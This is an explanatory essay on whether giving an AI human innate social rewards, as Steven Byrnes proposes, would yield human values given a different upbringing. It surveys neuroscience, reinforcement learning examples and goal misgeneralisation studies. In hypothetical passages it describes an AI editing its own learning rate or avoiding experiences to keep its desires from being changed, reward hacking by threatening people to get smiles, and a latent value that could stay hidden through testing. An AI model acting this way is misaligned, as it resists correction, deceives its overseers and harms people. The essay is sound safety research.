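# Whether human innate rewards would give an AI human values after a different upbringing

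## The question and the account of the brain behind it

Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from harming people, propose giving AI the rewards that human genes build into the brain, such as relief from hunger or pleasure in company. Neuroscientists would work out what those rewards are, and engineers would install them, perhaps after some editing, in an AI that learns from them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked the plan out in the most detail. In a summary he calls somewhat oversimplified, he says that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with prosocial goals and values. An AGI is an AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can do.

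Much of the difficulty comes from the difference in life experience. A child has a body that gets hungry and hurt, and learns from caregivers, in a society, over about twenty years. An AI would probably have no such body or community, and Byrnes guesses that it might go through the equivalent of those years in a week. It is far from obvious that the same rewards would then produce the same values.

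### Rewards, values and upbringing

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a signal that marks the result as good or bad, and does more of what was marked good. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that signal. Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) that the same algorithm can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on the reward and the data it gets. An innate drive is one component of the reward function that genes build into a brain.

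Values are the things a person or an AI wants for their own sake after learning, and they need not resemble the signal that trained them. Someone who loves a friend wants the friend to be well, and would usually refuse a pill that only made them believe the friend was well. Explicit goals can be even less directly tied to the genes. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. No inborn circuit contains the concept of debt, so the wish must come from a combination of drives and learned content.

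Upbringing here means everything a learner learns from: its body, caregivers, society, pace of life and data. If an AI keeps learning while in use, its upbringing continues after training ends. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents, who can arrange a childhood but not the distant city where the child later lives as an adult.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It starts out nearly useless and becomes useful by learning within a lifetime. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of its circuits. Some circuits run reflexes, such as goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards to the learning subsystem, so that an undernourished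 animal starts to find food rewarding. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status largely because different rewards train their broadly similar learning subsystems.

A mouse's escape from birds shows why a brain would need two systems. The mouse must run when a bird swoops, even if it has had no practice, and an expanding dark blob overhead is a good sign of a bird. The visual cortex may in time form some pattern of activity for expanding blobs, but which neurons carry it depends on the animal's experience, so genes cannot connect those neurons to the running circuit in advance. The mouse therefore needs a second, inborn visual system, which it has in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem.

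The same reasoning makes social motives hard to explain. People feel ashamed in front of a colleague and distressed when a friend is hurt, yet they have no inborn concept of "colleague" or "my friend is hurt". Some mechanism has to link an inborn signal to the right learned concept, a step known as grounding. An engineer who copies the reward would have to reproduce that step too.

Byrnes holds that every motive, including compassion and the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. His reasons, given in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), vary in strength. One is that if MuZero, a game-playing program, always received zero reward, it would produce random outputs forever and never take up a cause. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, as well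 as groups that orchestrate aggression. He also appeals to Hume's law, which holds that statements about what is never imply statements about what ought to be, though he grants that not everyone accepts it.

A count of cell types gives indirect anatomical evidence for Byrnes's division. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if Byrnes's division is right, because a general learning machine can repeat a few kinds of part many times, while a collection of special-purpose reflexes and rewards needs many kinds. The evidence is indirect because it comes from mice and because a count of cell types doesn't show what any of the cells reward.

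Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus involved in making isolation unpleasant and in driving the animal to seek company. Songbirds are perhaps the most relevant case. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises, and its dopamine neurons fire when a note comes closer to the memorised version. So an inborn reward can depend on something learned, and a bird with a different tutor would be rewarded for a different song. If human social rewards work in a similar way, the same drives could train quite different values in a different society.

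Byrnes himself calls this account a hypothesis in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He distinguishes it from the old "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a lizard brain. He calls that theory rubbish because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers. But many researchers reject his version too. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker belong to a tradition in which the cortex comes with innate modules, and other people say that evolution "pretrained" it. If genes also specify some of the cortex's content, an engineer who copies only the rewards omits part of what humans inherit, and the AI starts out less like a human child than Byrnes supposes.

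Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as far from validated in its details. Researchers have not worked out the circuits behind specific social instincts, and he thinks testing the ideas would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### How the proposal developed

An early version, *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), started with emotions that all mammals share. It broke human values down into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, it drew on affective neuroscience, which looks for the brain systems behind basic emotions. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma and colleagues, 2018) lists these systems as play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care.

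Unlike in Byrnes's plan, the AI that Sarma, Hay and colleagues proposed would infer what people value by watching them. Mammalian values would serve as its rough first guess, so that it needed fewer examples and made fewer harmful mistakes. They imagined an AI with a mammalian core working through all of digitised literature and cinema, and expected its values to gradually take on the finer features of human society. They thought values that came from accidents of history might also arise in the AI, but not necessarily. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they also conceded that there are major controversies in the sciences on which the idea rests.

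In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues considered "neuromorphic" AGI, a machine that imitates the essential computations of human thought. They argued that reasoning by analogy with humans is justified for such a machine, though not for other kinds of AI. They also suggested that drives toward social interaction may be essential for its intellect to develop at all. If that were right, the builders of a capable AI would have to give it social drives whether or not they cared about safety.

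Byrnes disagrees, which is a large part of why he thinks the problem is urgent. *Two subsystems* points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans even though their social instincts are very different from most people's. He concludes that general intelligence needs some drives, probably curiosity and perhaps an inborn attraction to human speech, but not the social ones. A brain-like AGI would have what he calls a reward function slot in its source code, and programmers could put any reward function there. He expects that by default they will choose one that is easy to write and commercially useful, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. They would use human social drives only if somebody first worked out how those drives operate and then persuaded developers to include them. His main candidates for these drives are reward from thinking that a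 friend feels good and reward from thinking that an admired person approves of oneself.

Byrnes published his fifteen-part series on brain-like AGI in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) included a chapter on inferring the brain's rewards in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience might offer. They call Byrnes's proposal a valuable synthesis but do not evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with others they cover. They note that little is known about the rewards that matter most here, those behind affection, recognition and parental care. Marblestone, a co-author of the survey, then presented Byrnes's theory in *Asterisk*. He adds that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models, which learn mainly from text, turn out to be enough for general intelligence. That condition applies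 to the whole line of work.

### What "human values" could mean

The phrase covers at least three targets, and an AI could hit one and miss another.

"Human values" can mean the values of one culture, such as the moral outlook of present-day Korea or Denmark. On Sarma and Hay's breakdown, such an outlook contains thousands of years of history that a reward function lacks. The AI would have to learn the outlook from people or their records, as children do. Byrnes notes that people raised in radically different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good and ethical life, even though their brains produce much the same rewards.

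It can also mean any values that some actual person holds. This definition includes many more values and is less reassuring. Mineault and colleagues discuss whether humans are safe, and mention warfare, favouritism toward one's own group, and failure to cooperate across social boundaries. An AI could have exactly the values of a would-be tyrant, and its builders could still truthfully say that it had human values.

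The phrase can also mean caring about people enough that they are safe. The AI would not kill, subjugate or abandon them, even when it could and doing so would help it get something else it wanted. An AI might meet this standard with tastes and ambitions no human has ever had. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones, because two parties competing for the same niche tend to come into conflict.

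An AI with an unusual upbringing would almost certainly lack the outlook of a particular culture unless someone set out to teach it. Its values might still fall within the human range, depending on how much human values already vary among people who have lived unusual lives. Whether it would care about people depends on which drives produce care and what experiences those drives need in order to produce it.

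### The easy and the hard safety argument

Byrnes describes two ways a team that has built such an AI could argue that it will behave well. If the AI fell within the human range in every respect, the argument would be easy and reliable. The team could look at people, since whatever is true of people would be true of the AI. Otherwise the argument is hard, because the team has to understand how innate drives and life experience combine to form moral intuitions, then use that theory to work out which drives and experience would produce the character it wants. Byrnes likens the missing theory to a whole textbook that nobody has written.

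Byrnes thinks only the hard argument is available, because "in every respect" is such a strict condition. The AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. The copy of the drives will also be imperfect, and he suggests it is realistic to hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuition and behaviour. The AI might have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human head, and he sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness that would help predict the effect. Even well-meant changes to the drives would make the AI less like a human. He believes separate circuits underlie schadenfreude and compassion, so designers could turn schadenfreude down and compassion up, possibly beyond anything found in people, though he expects this to have side effects.

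Byrnes doubts that either testing the AI or looking inside it would be enough on its own. A brain-like AGI keeps learning as it runs, so any inspection of what it wants goes out of date.

Still, differences among people provide some evidence. People differ a great deal in body, in upbringing and, to some extent, in their innate drives. If human values survive a large change in one of these, there is some reason to hope that an AI's values would survive a similar change, and if they don't, that is a warning to the designers. Such cases cannot restore the easy argument, because an AI would differ from humans in many ways at once, but they are the obvious place to start on the textbook.

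Expectations vary widely. Byrnes thinks an AI with the right social instincts would probably turn out well in a loving human family, but doubts that such a childhood is practical or necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects kind parents to achieve nothing unless the AI's designers have built in the capacity to respond to them. Jilk, in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, thinks alignment is much more likely if the AI follows the human model throughout and grows up much as a child does. Mineault and colleagues expect a naive copy to reproduce human vices as well as virtues, so they favour copying selectively. Marblestone hopes the brain will offer useful lessons, but warns that even a perfect understanding of how it steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, one of Jilk's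 co-authors on the 2017 paper still endorses much of that paper's logic but not its optimism. He notes that human instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and argues that people themselves are not well aligned outside their particular societal context, which an AGI would not share.

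## How innate rewards and upbringing combine to form values

A small calculation shows how the same drive can lead two learners to want opposite things.

### One reward function, two sets of values

Suppose a learner has a single social drive. It gets a reward of 1 when a person it admires smiles at it, and 0 otherwise. For each act it keeps a running estimate, V, of how good that act is. After every try it updates the estimate:

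V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward it has just received, and the learning rate α sets how far V moves toward r. With α = 0.1, V moves a tenth of the way, so a V of 0.8 falls to 0.72 if no smile comes and rises to 0.82 if one does. Over many tries, V hovers around the share of tries that earn a smile.

Two copies of the learner grow up in different societies. In upbringing A, sharing food earns a smile 80% of the time and raiding outsiders earns one 10% of the time. In upbringing B the figures are swapped, because the people the learner admires are proud of a good raid. Learner A ends up valuing sharing at about 0.8 and raiding at about 0.1, and learner B ends up with the reverse. Their reward functions are identical, so an engineer who inspected only those could not tell which learner had come to favor raiding.

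Next, learner B moves to a world where sharing earns a smile 80% of the time and raiding 20%. The result depends on which actions B tries there.

| Learner B's average estimates | Sharing | Raiding |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After 8 tries of each act | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| After 20 tries of each act | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| After a long time of only raiding | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If it tries both acts, it comes to prefer sharing after about eight tries of each. If it only repeats raiding, the act it already prefers, its estimate for raiding levels off at about 0.2. That is still above its old estimate of 0.1 for sharing, so on these averages it never switches, even though sharing would now bring four times as many smiles.

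In an actual run, rewards vary around their average. Seven raids in a row without a smile would lower learner B's estimate for raiding from 0.2 to just under 0.1, and it would then try sharing and find that sharing earns smiles. So it would probably switch to sharing eventually. But if sharing had never earned a smile in its childhood, its estimate for sharing would be 0. No run of failed raids could lower its estimate for raiding to 0, so it would keep raiding permanently.

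Learner B likes the idea of a raid and doesn't have to be thinking about smiles. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes gives the similar example of Carol, whose decision about taking cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind. Whether cocaine would reward her, and whether she expects it to, are separate questions.

The example leaves out nearly everything else about a life. Christian, Nasvytis and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is a powerful model of animal behaviour in short, controlled experiments but does not readily explain how behaviour develops over a lifetime.

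### Whether later life washes out childhood

Byrnes expects most learners to end up like learner B, which tries both acts. He thinks that, for the most part, people keep learning all their lives and drift toward whatever suits their inborn rewards where they now live, rather than sticking with habits of thought they learned as children. His reason is that a long life involves a lot of "shaking the jar". People move, change jobs, fall in love and make new friends, and so they try ways of living that their childhood hid from them or made unattractive.

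His evidence includes heritability studies, in which the effects of parenting style tend to fade as children grow up. He also points to fast shifts in public opinion, such as Americans' growing support for gay marriage, and to people who behave quite differently with friends than with family. He accepts that some things do persist, such as childhood phobias and regional accents.

Byrnes adds that parents control less of a child's reward than they think. As an illustration, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded for them 3,000 times a day. Parents' praise might come only a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even welcome it. An AI's developers would have a large advantage over parents because they write the reward function, but they too would struggle to reward the right thought at the right moment.

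Byrnes proposes, as a first approximation, that designers of an AI that keeps learning in the real world should mostly forget about its childhood, because its values will come to depend on its reward function and the world it works in. The proposal assumes continual learning, which most current systems of this kind lack. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write that developers usually train an agent, stop its learning, and retrain it only when its performance gets worse. They argue that deployed agents should never stop adapting, because the world changes after deployment.

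Byrnes calls his first approximation oversimplified, and gives several reasons why an AI's childhood could matter more than a person's. He expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. Learner B could destroy the outsiders in its first week, before it would have come to prefer sharing in its third. An AI could also modify itself, since code is much easier to edit than a brain. Learner B could set its own α to zero and remain a raider permanently.

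An AI might well want to keep its desires from changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a man who has campaigned for years to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An AI with plans for the distant future would have the same reason to protect its desires. It could do so without editing its code, by avoiding experiences that might change them, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Byrnes regards this self-protection as a very strong default, but not an inevitable one, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

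One reader of that essay doubted that the effects of childhood fade so easily. Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food from unrelated signals, the reader argued, and an AI could likewise learn to expect reward from almost anything in its early environment. Byrnes replied that animals also unlearn. A mouse that associates a certain smell with cheese will generally lose the association once the cheese stops coming. The arithmetic above supports both of them. A learner unlearns quickly if it keeps encountering the evidence, but not at all if it avoids that evidence, whether by habit or on purpose.

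### Stopping too early or too late

If designers liked the values their AI had at some point, they could turn off further learning. Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes someone's picture of the world but not their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but designers might limit the learning that changes its desires.

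Suppose learner A, the sharer, discovers a third act, threatening the admired person until they smile, which works every time. Its estimate for threatening starts at 0 and reaches about 0.88 after 20 tries, above the 0.8 for sharing. The learning is working correctly, since the reward function rewards smiles and threats produce more of them. Byrnes uses the term "over-sculpting" for learning that fits an AI's desires so closely to the reward function that the AI comes to exploit the function's mistakes. The resulting behaviour is known as specification gaming, or reward hacking. He thinks learning pushes steadily in this direction, so we should expect more of this behaviour the longer it runs.

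Stopping early causes under-sculpting. The AI keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, which depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps on chance. Byrnes calls this the minor problem. The major one is that the AI will meet situations its concepts don't fit. Suppose its designers have made it want "human flourishing", and new technology then makes possible something that is flourishing in some respects and not in others. A person would think about the case, notice how they felt about it, and form a view based on their social instincts. An AI whose desires are no longer shaped by such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or feel nothing. Byrnes argues that people underestimate this problem because when they ask themselves whether something counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept appears to work everywhere.

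Researchers disagree about how bad this would be. Some expect a catastrophe, and others expect the AI to drift off course or to bring about a future that is merely less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans toward catastrophe but admits he has no crisp argument for it, and he offers no solution to the dilemma.

Byrnes thinks evolution found a partial way to keep people from learning not to care about those they can harm without consequence. Most people would refuse to press a button that killed billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a cup of bubble tea for their spouse, even though they have never seen an alien, the aliens are too far away ever to meet, and nobody would find out. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns what compassion responds to only while other people are physically present, so people who get away with harming someone absent don't learn to stop caring about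 absent people. If he is right, engineers who copied the reward but let the AI learn from it at all times would leave out an essential limit on when that learning happens.

A reader objected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing such buttons, and that fear of getting caught keeps people decent more than compassion does. Byrnes largely agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, not to show how common they are. That makes it a much weaker basis for trusting a copy, particularly one that might be hard to catch.

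### What the learner takes the reward to be about

In the example so far, the learner knows which act earned the smile. In life, many things happen at once. A girl gives her cousin some bread, and her uncle, who is watching, smiles. She might come to like sharing, or feeding that cousin, or having her uncle watch her.

Shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how values form, starts from this idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this creates an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active when they are with the friend or think of them. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. A person has many shards,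 and when several are active at once, they push the person toward different plans.

On this view, values are tied to contexts. Someone who grew up sharing at home and raiding abroad could have both habits and show one or the other depending on where they were. If they moved to a peaceful city, the raiding shard might stay inactive for years without weakening, because nothing there would trigger it. This would worry a safety team more than an average that slides smoothly from 0.8 to 0.2, since an AI might behave well throughout its testing and still have a shard that only an unusual situation would activate.

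In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, raised a moral version of the ambiguity with Yudkowsky. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", because the punishment fits both lessons equally well.

Experiments with small AI agents show the same thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its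 abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers intended.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. So an upbringing may not need to cover every situation, as long as some of it distinguishes the intended goal from goals that usually lead to the same behavior. The difficulty is knowing which goals to distinguish. Moving a coin is easy, but it is much harder to arrange a childhood in which being kind regularly differs from appearing kind and only real kindness earns a reward.

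*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to automatically find situations that reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent could have obtained in a level and the reward it did obtain. An agent that always runs to the end has high regret in levels where the coin is in the middle, so a trainer who keeps choosing high-regret levels will tend to expose the mistake. Choosing levels where the agent gets little reward can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent. The method still relies on a reward function that is correct in the new levels. A reward for getting the coin meets this requirement, but a reward for smiles would be wrong in levels where the agent can produce smiles with threats.

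A learner can also mistake a means for an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it went on collecting keys it had no use for before opening the remaining chests. Engineers can make the same mistake when they write a reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analysed a simple world in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant middle stage, with a reward of −1, to reach a large but rare reward. If the reward function credits the middle stage with even a twentieth of that later reward, and the later reward is large and rare enough, the best policy by that function is to stay in the middle stage forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the true rewards. They show that a standard method of inferring rewards from human choices produces this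 kind of error, because people choose things partly for what those things lead to. Neuroscientists who tried to infer the brain's rewards from people's choices would run the same risk.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing the effect of an upbringing in a machine. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most of the agents trained first with one goal object and then with another. They then tested which object each agent would go for in all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had not seen in training.

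For about 90% of the object pairs held back from the fitting, a simple ranking of objects correctly predicted which one an agent would pick more often, although nothing in training had required consistency between unfamiliar objects. What an agent learned to value in the first stage persisted through the second, even when it was not part of the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent came to value that feature more and put much less value on whatever was new. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

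These results seem to be only limited evidence against Byrnes's washing-out. The second set of mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent had no chance to learn that the old one no longer brought reward, much like a learner B that never tries sharing. The blocking effect is stronger evidence. It suggests that an early value can prevent a later one from forming even while the learner is collecting reward for the right object, because the old value already accounts for its success.

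It is difficult to guess in advance which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young still predicted preferences well from the training history alone, using a model that tracks a few hidden variables. The model also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This is a small part of the textbook Byrnes wants, and it covers only agents in an eight-by-eight maze.

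### A loving home for another kind of mind

Yudkowsky argues in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that even if upbringing matters this much, we can't neglect the reward function and rely on being good parents to the AI, because good parenting only works with the right machinery inside the AI. The title comes from a television plot he heard about second-hand. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise. Their captain pries the control lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

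He argues that kind parents are a lever of this sort. People notice upbringing because it varies between families, but overlook the inborn machinery that responds to it because every human child has it. He compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The animal needs genes for growing the coat, sensing cold and connecting the two, even though the cold appears to produce the coat. A conditional response therefore takes more inherited machinery than an unconditional one. Children who return kindness for kindness have such a conditional response. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips lacks it, so it will still maximise paperclips if it is raised lovingly.

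Cross-fostering, in which one species raises the young of another, gives a rough test. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike. Gua was quicker than Donald at some early tasks, such as eating with a spoon, and she offered kisses to make up after a scolding. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food barks. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, far too early to show what Gua would be like as an adult.

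Other families raised chimpanzees for longer. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised Viki from the late 1940s and, after years of coaching, taught her to say about four words. When she sorted photographs into people and animals, she put her own picture with the people. Maurice and Jane Temerlin raised Lucy from infancy in the 1960s and 1970s. She learned signs and made tea for visitors, but she grew too strong and destructive to live in a house, and they sent her to Africa. In 2009 Travis, a chimpanzee who had lived with a family in Connecticut since he was a baby, mauled his owner's friend, whom he had known for years.

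These cases support Yudkowsky's main point, but they also show that living in a human home had a considerable effect on the chimpanzees, which showed affection, imitated people and perhaps felt they belonged among them. The cases are poor evidence about drives in particular, because a chimpanzee differs from a child in its capacity to learn as well as in what it finds rewarding, and the families who wrote books about their chimpanzees did not run controlled trials.

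Wolves and dogs make a fairer comparison because they are so closely related. József Topál and colleagues (2005) tested 16-week-old pups with a procedure psychologists use to measure infants' attachment to their mothers. Dog pups treated their carer differently from a stranger, whether they had been hand-raised or had stayed with their mothers and had much less human contact. Hand-raised wolf pups did not. Ádám Miklósi and colleagues (2003) had earlier given hand-raised wolves and dogs an unsolvable food puzzle. The dogs soon looked round at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept working at the puzzle. In these tests, thousands of years of breeding affected behaviour more than months of close human care did.

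A later study suggests that wolves and dogs differ less sharply. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) hand-raised ten wolves and twelve dogs in Sweden under the same conditions and tested them at 23 weeks. Like the dogs, the wolves clearly distinguished a familiar person from a stranger and sought more contact with the familiar person. So at least some wolves share part of dogs' innate capacity for attachment to people, and small differences in age or rearing may determine whether they show it. The wolves probably illustrate the risk from an AI with an approximate copy of human drives better than the paperclip maximiser does. Such an AI might respond to a good upbringing in many ways but not in a few that matter.

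Yudkowsky also objects to copying the human response to upbringing, because it is sloppy and includes things nobody should want in a machine, such as lasting resentment at low status. He thought it would be easier to program unconditional niceness than niceness that depends on kind but strict parents. Byrnes quotes the essay with approval and agrees that upbringing can't rescue a bad reward function. He also says that every reward function in the published reinforcement learning literature is so bad that no training environment could make up for it in an AGI. But he treats the human machinery as something to find and edit, whereas Yudkowsky thought building a close imitation of it would be stupid and dangerous.

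### Human drives without a caregiver

The reverse case is a child with ordinary human drives and almost nobody to respond to them. Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu placed very large numbers of children in state institutions, where one staff member might look after a dozen or more. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, began there around 2000. The researchers assessed 136 children between 6 and 31 months old living in six institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families and left the other half in usual care. The project recruited and paid the foster families itself because Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time. The researchers also compared these children with 72 others who had never lived in an institution.

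The study is so valuable because chance decided which children were placed with families. In ordinary adoption, the children chosen may be healthier or more appealing than the others. The researchers did not require any child to stay in an institution, and many of the children assigned to care as usual left over the years. The team still analysed all the children by their original group, so the results probably understate the effect of living with a family.

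| | Secure attachment at 42 months | Average IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Care as usual | 17.5% | 73 |
| Foster care | 49% | 81 |
| Never in an institution | 65% | 109 |

Secure attachment means roughly that a child uses a caregiver as a base for exploring and goes to them for comfort when upset. Foster care nearly tripled the share of children who were securely attached. IQ improved much less, and children placed before about age two tended to gain the most. The remaining gap between the foster children and those who were never in an institution is weaker evidence about care, because children were not randomly assigned to these two groups, which may also have differed in their genes or in their mothers' health during pregnancy.

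The result nearest to values comes from Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015), who measured callous-unemotional traits at about age 12. These traits include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Children who had ever lived in an institution scored higher on average than those who never had. Among the boys, those randomly assigned to foster care scored lower than those left in care as usual, and the benefit seemed to come from caregivers responding to the boys' distress. The researchers did not find this benefit among the girls.

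So human drives don't reliably produce concern for others. They seem to need a responsive caregiver, and the effects of lacking one early in life were still visible a decade later, even though most of these children had since spent years living with families and going to school. Byrnes cites the Romanian orphanages as an extreme case in which childhood matters. An AI with a perfect copy of human drives could also depend on such care, and might turn out callous if its training provided no equivalent.

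For a designer, the study's main limitation is that children in institutions lacked affection, conversation, play and a stable adult all at once, and random assignment to a family restored all of these together. Designers therefore can't determine from the study which of these the drives require, or whether a machine could get the required ones from something other than a person.

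## The human social rewards that an AI would be given

Byrnes would give an AI only a small part of what humans inherit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes four social rewards that he calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. He proposes to keep only the first two. All four are hypothetical, and nobody has yet found the brain circuit that he thinks produces them.

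### One circuit, four rewards

Byrnes set out this circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it becomes active when a person notices someone else or thinks about them. He draws it as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to multiplying three quantities:

reward = F × A × P

P is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is the bodily arousal that comes with noticing the person, which is larger when more is at stake. Suppose a woman likes both her neighbour and her boss, so that F is 1 for each, but A is 0.2 for the neighbour and 0.8 for the boss. If both look unhappy, with a P of −0.5, she gets a reward of −0.1 from the neighbour and −0.4 from the boss. If she hated her boss, F would be −1, and the same unhappy face would give her a reward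 of 0.4.

What she learns to want also depends on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| She sees them as a friend | Sympathy: she wants them to be happy | Approval: she wants them to like and admire her |
| She sees them as an enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants them to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

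On this theory, the desire for approval needs no separate mechanism. A person's circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with her, turns to face her or says "hey", and whoever does so is almost always thinking about her at that moment. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room would grow up caring more about being admired than about other people's happiness.

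Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his argument proceeds. He is sure that animals have inborn detectors for members of their own species, but he calls the circuit speculative and oversimplified at best.

Sympathy is the easier reward to trace into adult life. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that it produces both the wish to help a friend and much of the appeal of general principles, such as preventing suffering in any creature that can feel. People judge such a principle partly by whether the thought of it seems good, and sympathy affects whether it does. Sympathy can also make people look away from suffering, because looking away stops the bad feeling too.

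Approval reward has more varied effects. Byrnes argues that it produces the desire for credit and prestige, the fear of blame, and the habit of following norms. People mostly follow the norms of those they admire, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds.

The reward can also come from thought alone. If someone realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment, they feel pleased at that moment. Byrnes thinks most people learn to imagine how they look to those they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and get a little reward each time. He calls the result pride, and it affects which of their wishes people regard as truly their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors, he might see the walks as his real wish and the reading as a weakness. If his friends are bookish, he might see them the other way round.

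Byrnes attributes play, love, lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared to other circuits, and sees basically no use for those circuits in making an AI safe. He argues that affectionate love relies on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval. If he is wrong, leaving love out is risky, because the Romanian study suggests that a child's bond with a caregiver strongly affects the child's later concern for others.

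### Why sympathy would not be enough

An AI with only sympathy reward would learn to want people to feel pleasure, regardless of how they come to feel it or whether they agree. Byrnes expects a powerful AI with this desire to pursue it ruthlessly, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

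Byrnes sees a weak form of the same impulse in people. Sympathy gives someone a slight motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people wouldn't do it, he argues, because approval reward usually gives them a stronger motive not to. They would be ashamed to do it, and they take pride in respecting their friends' choices.

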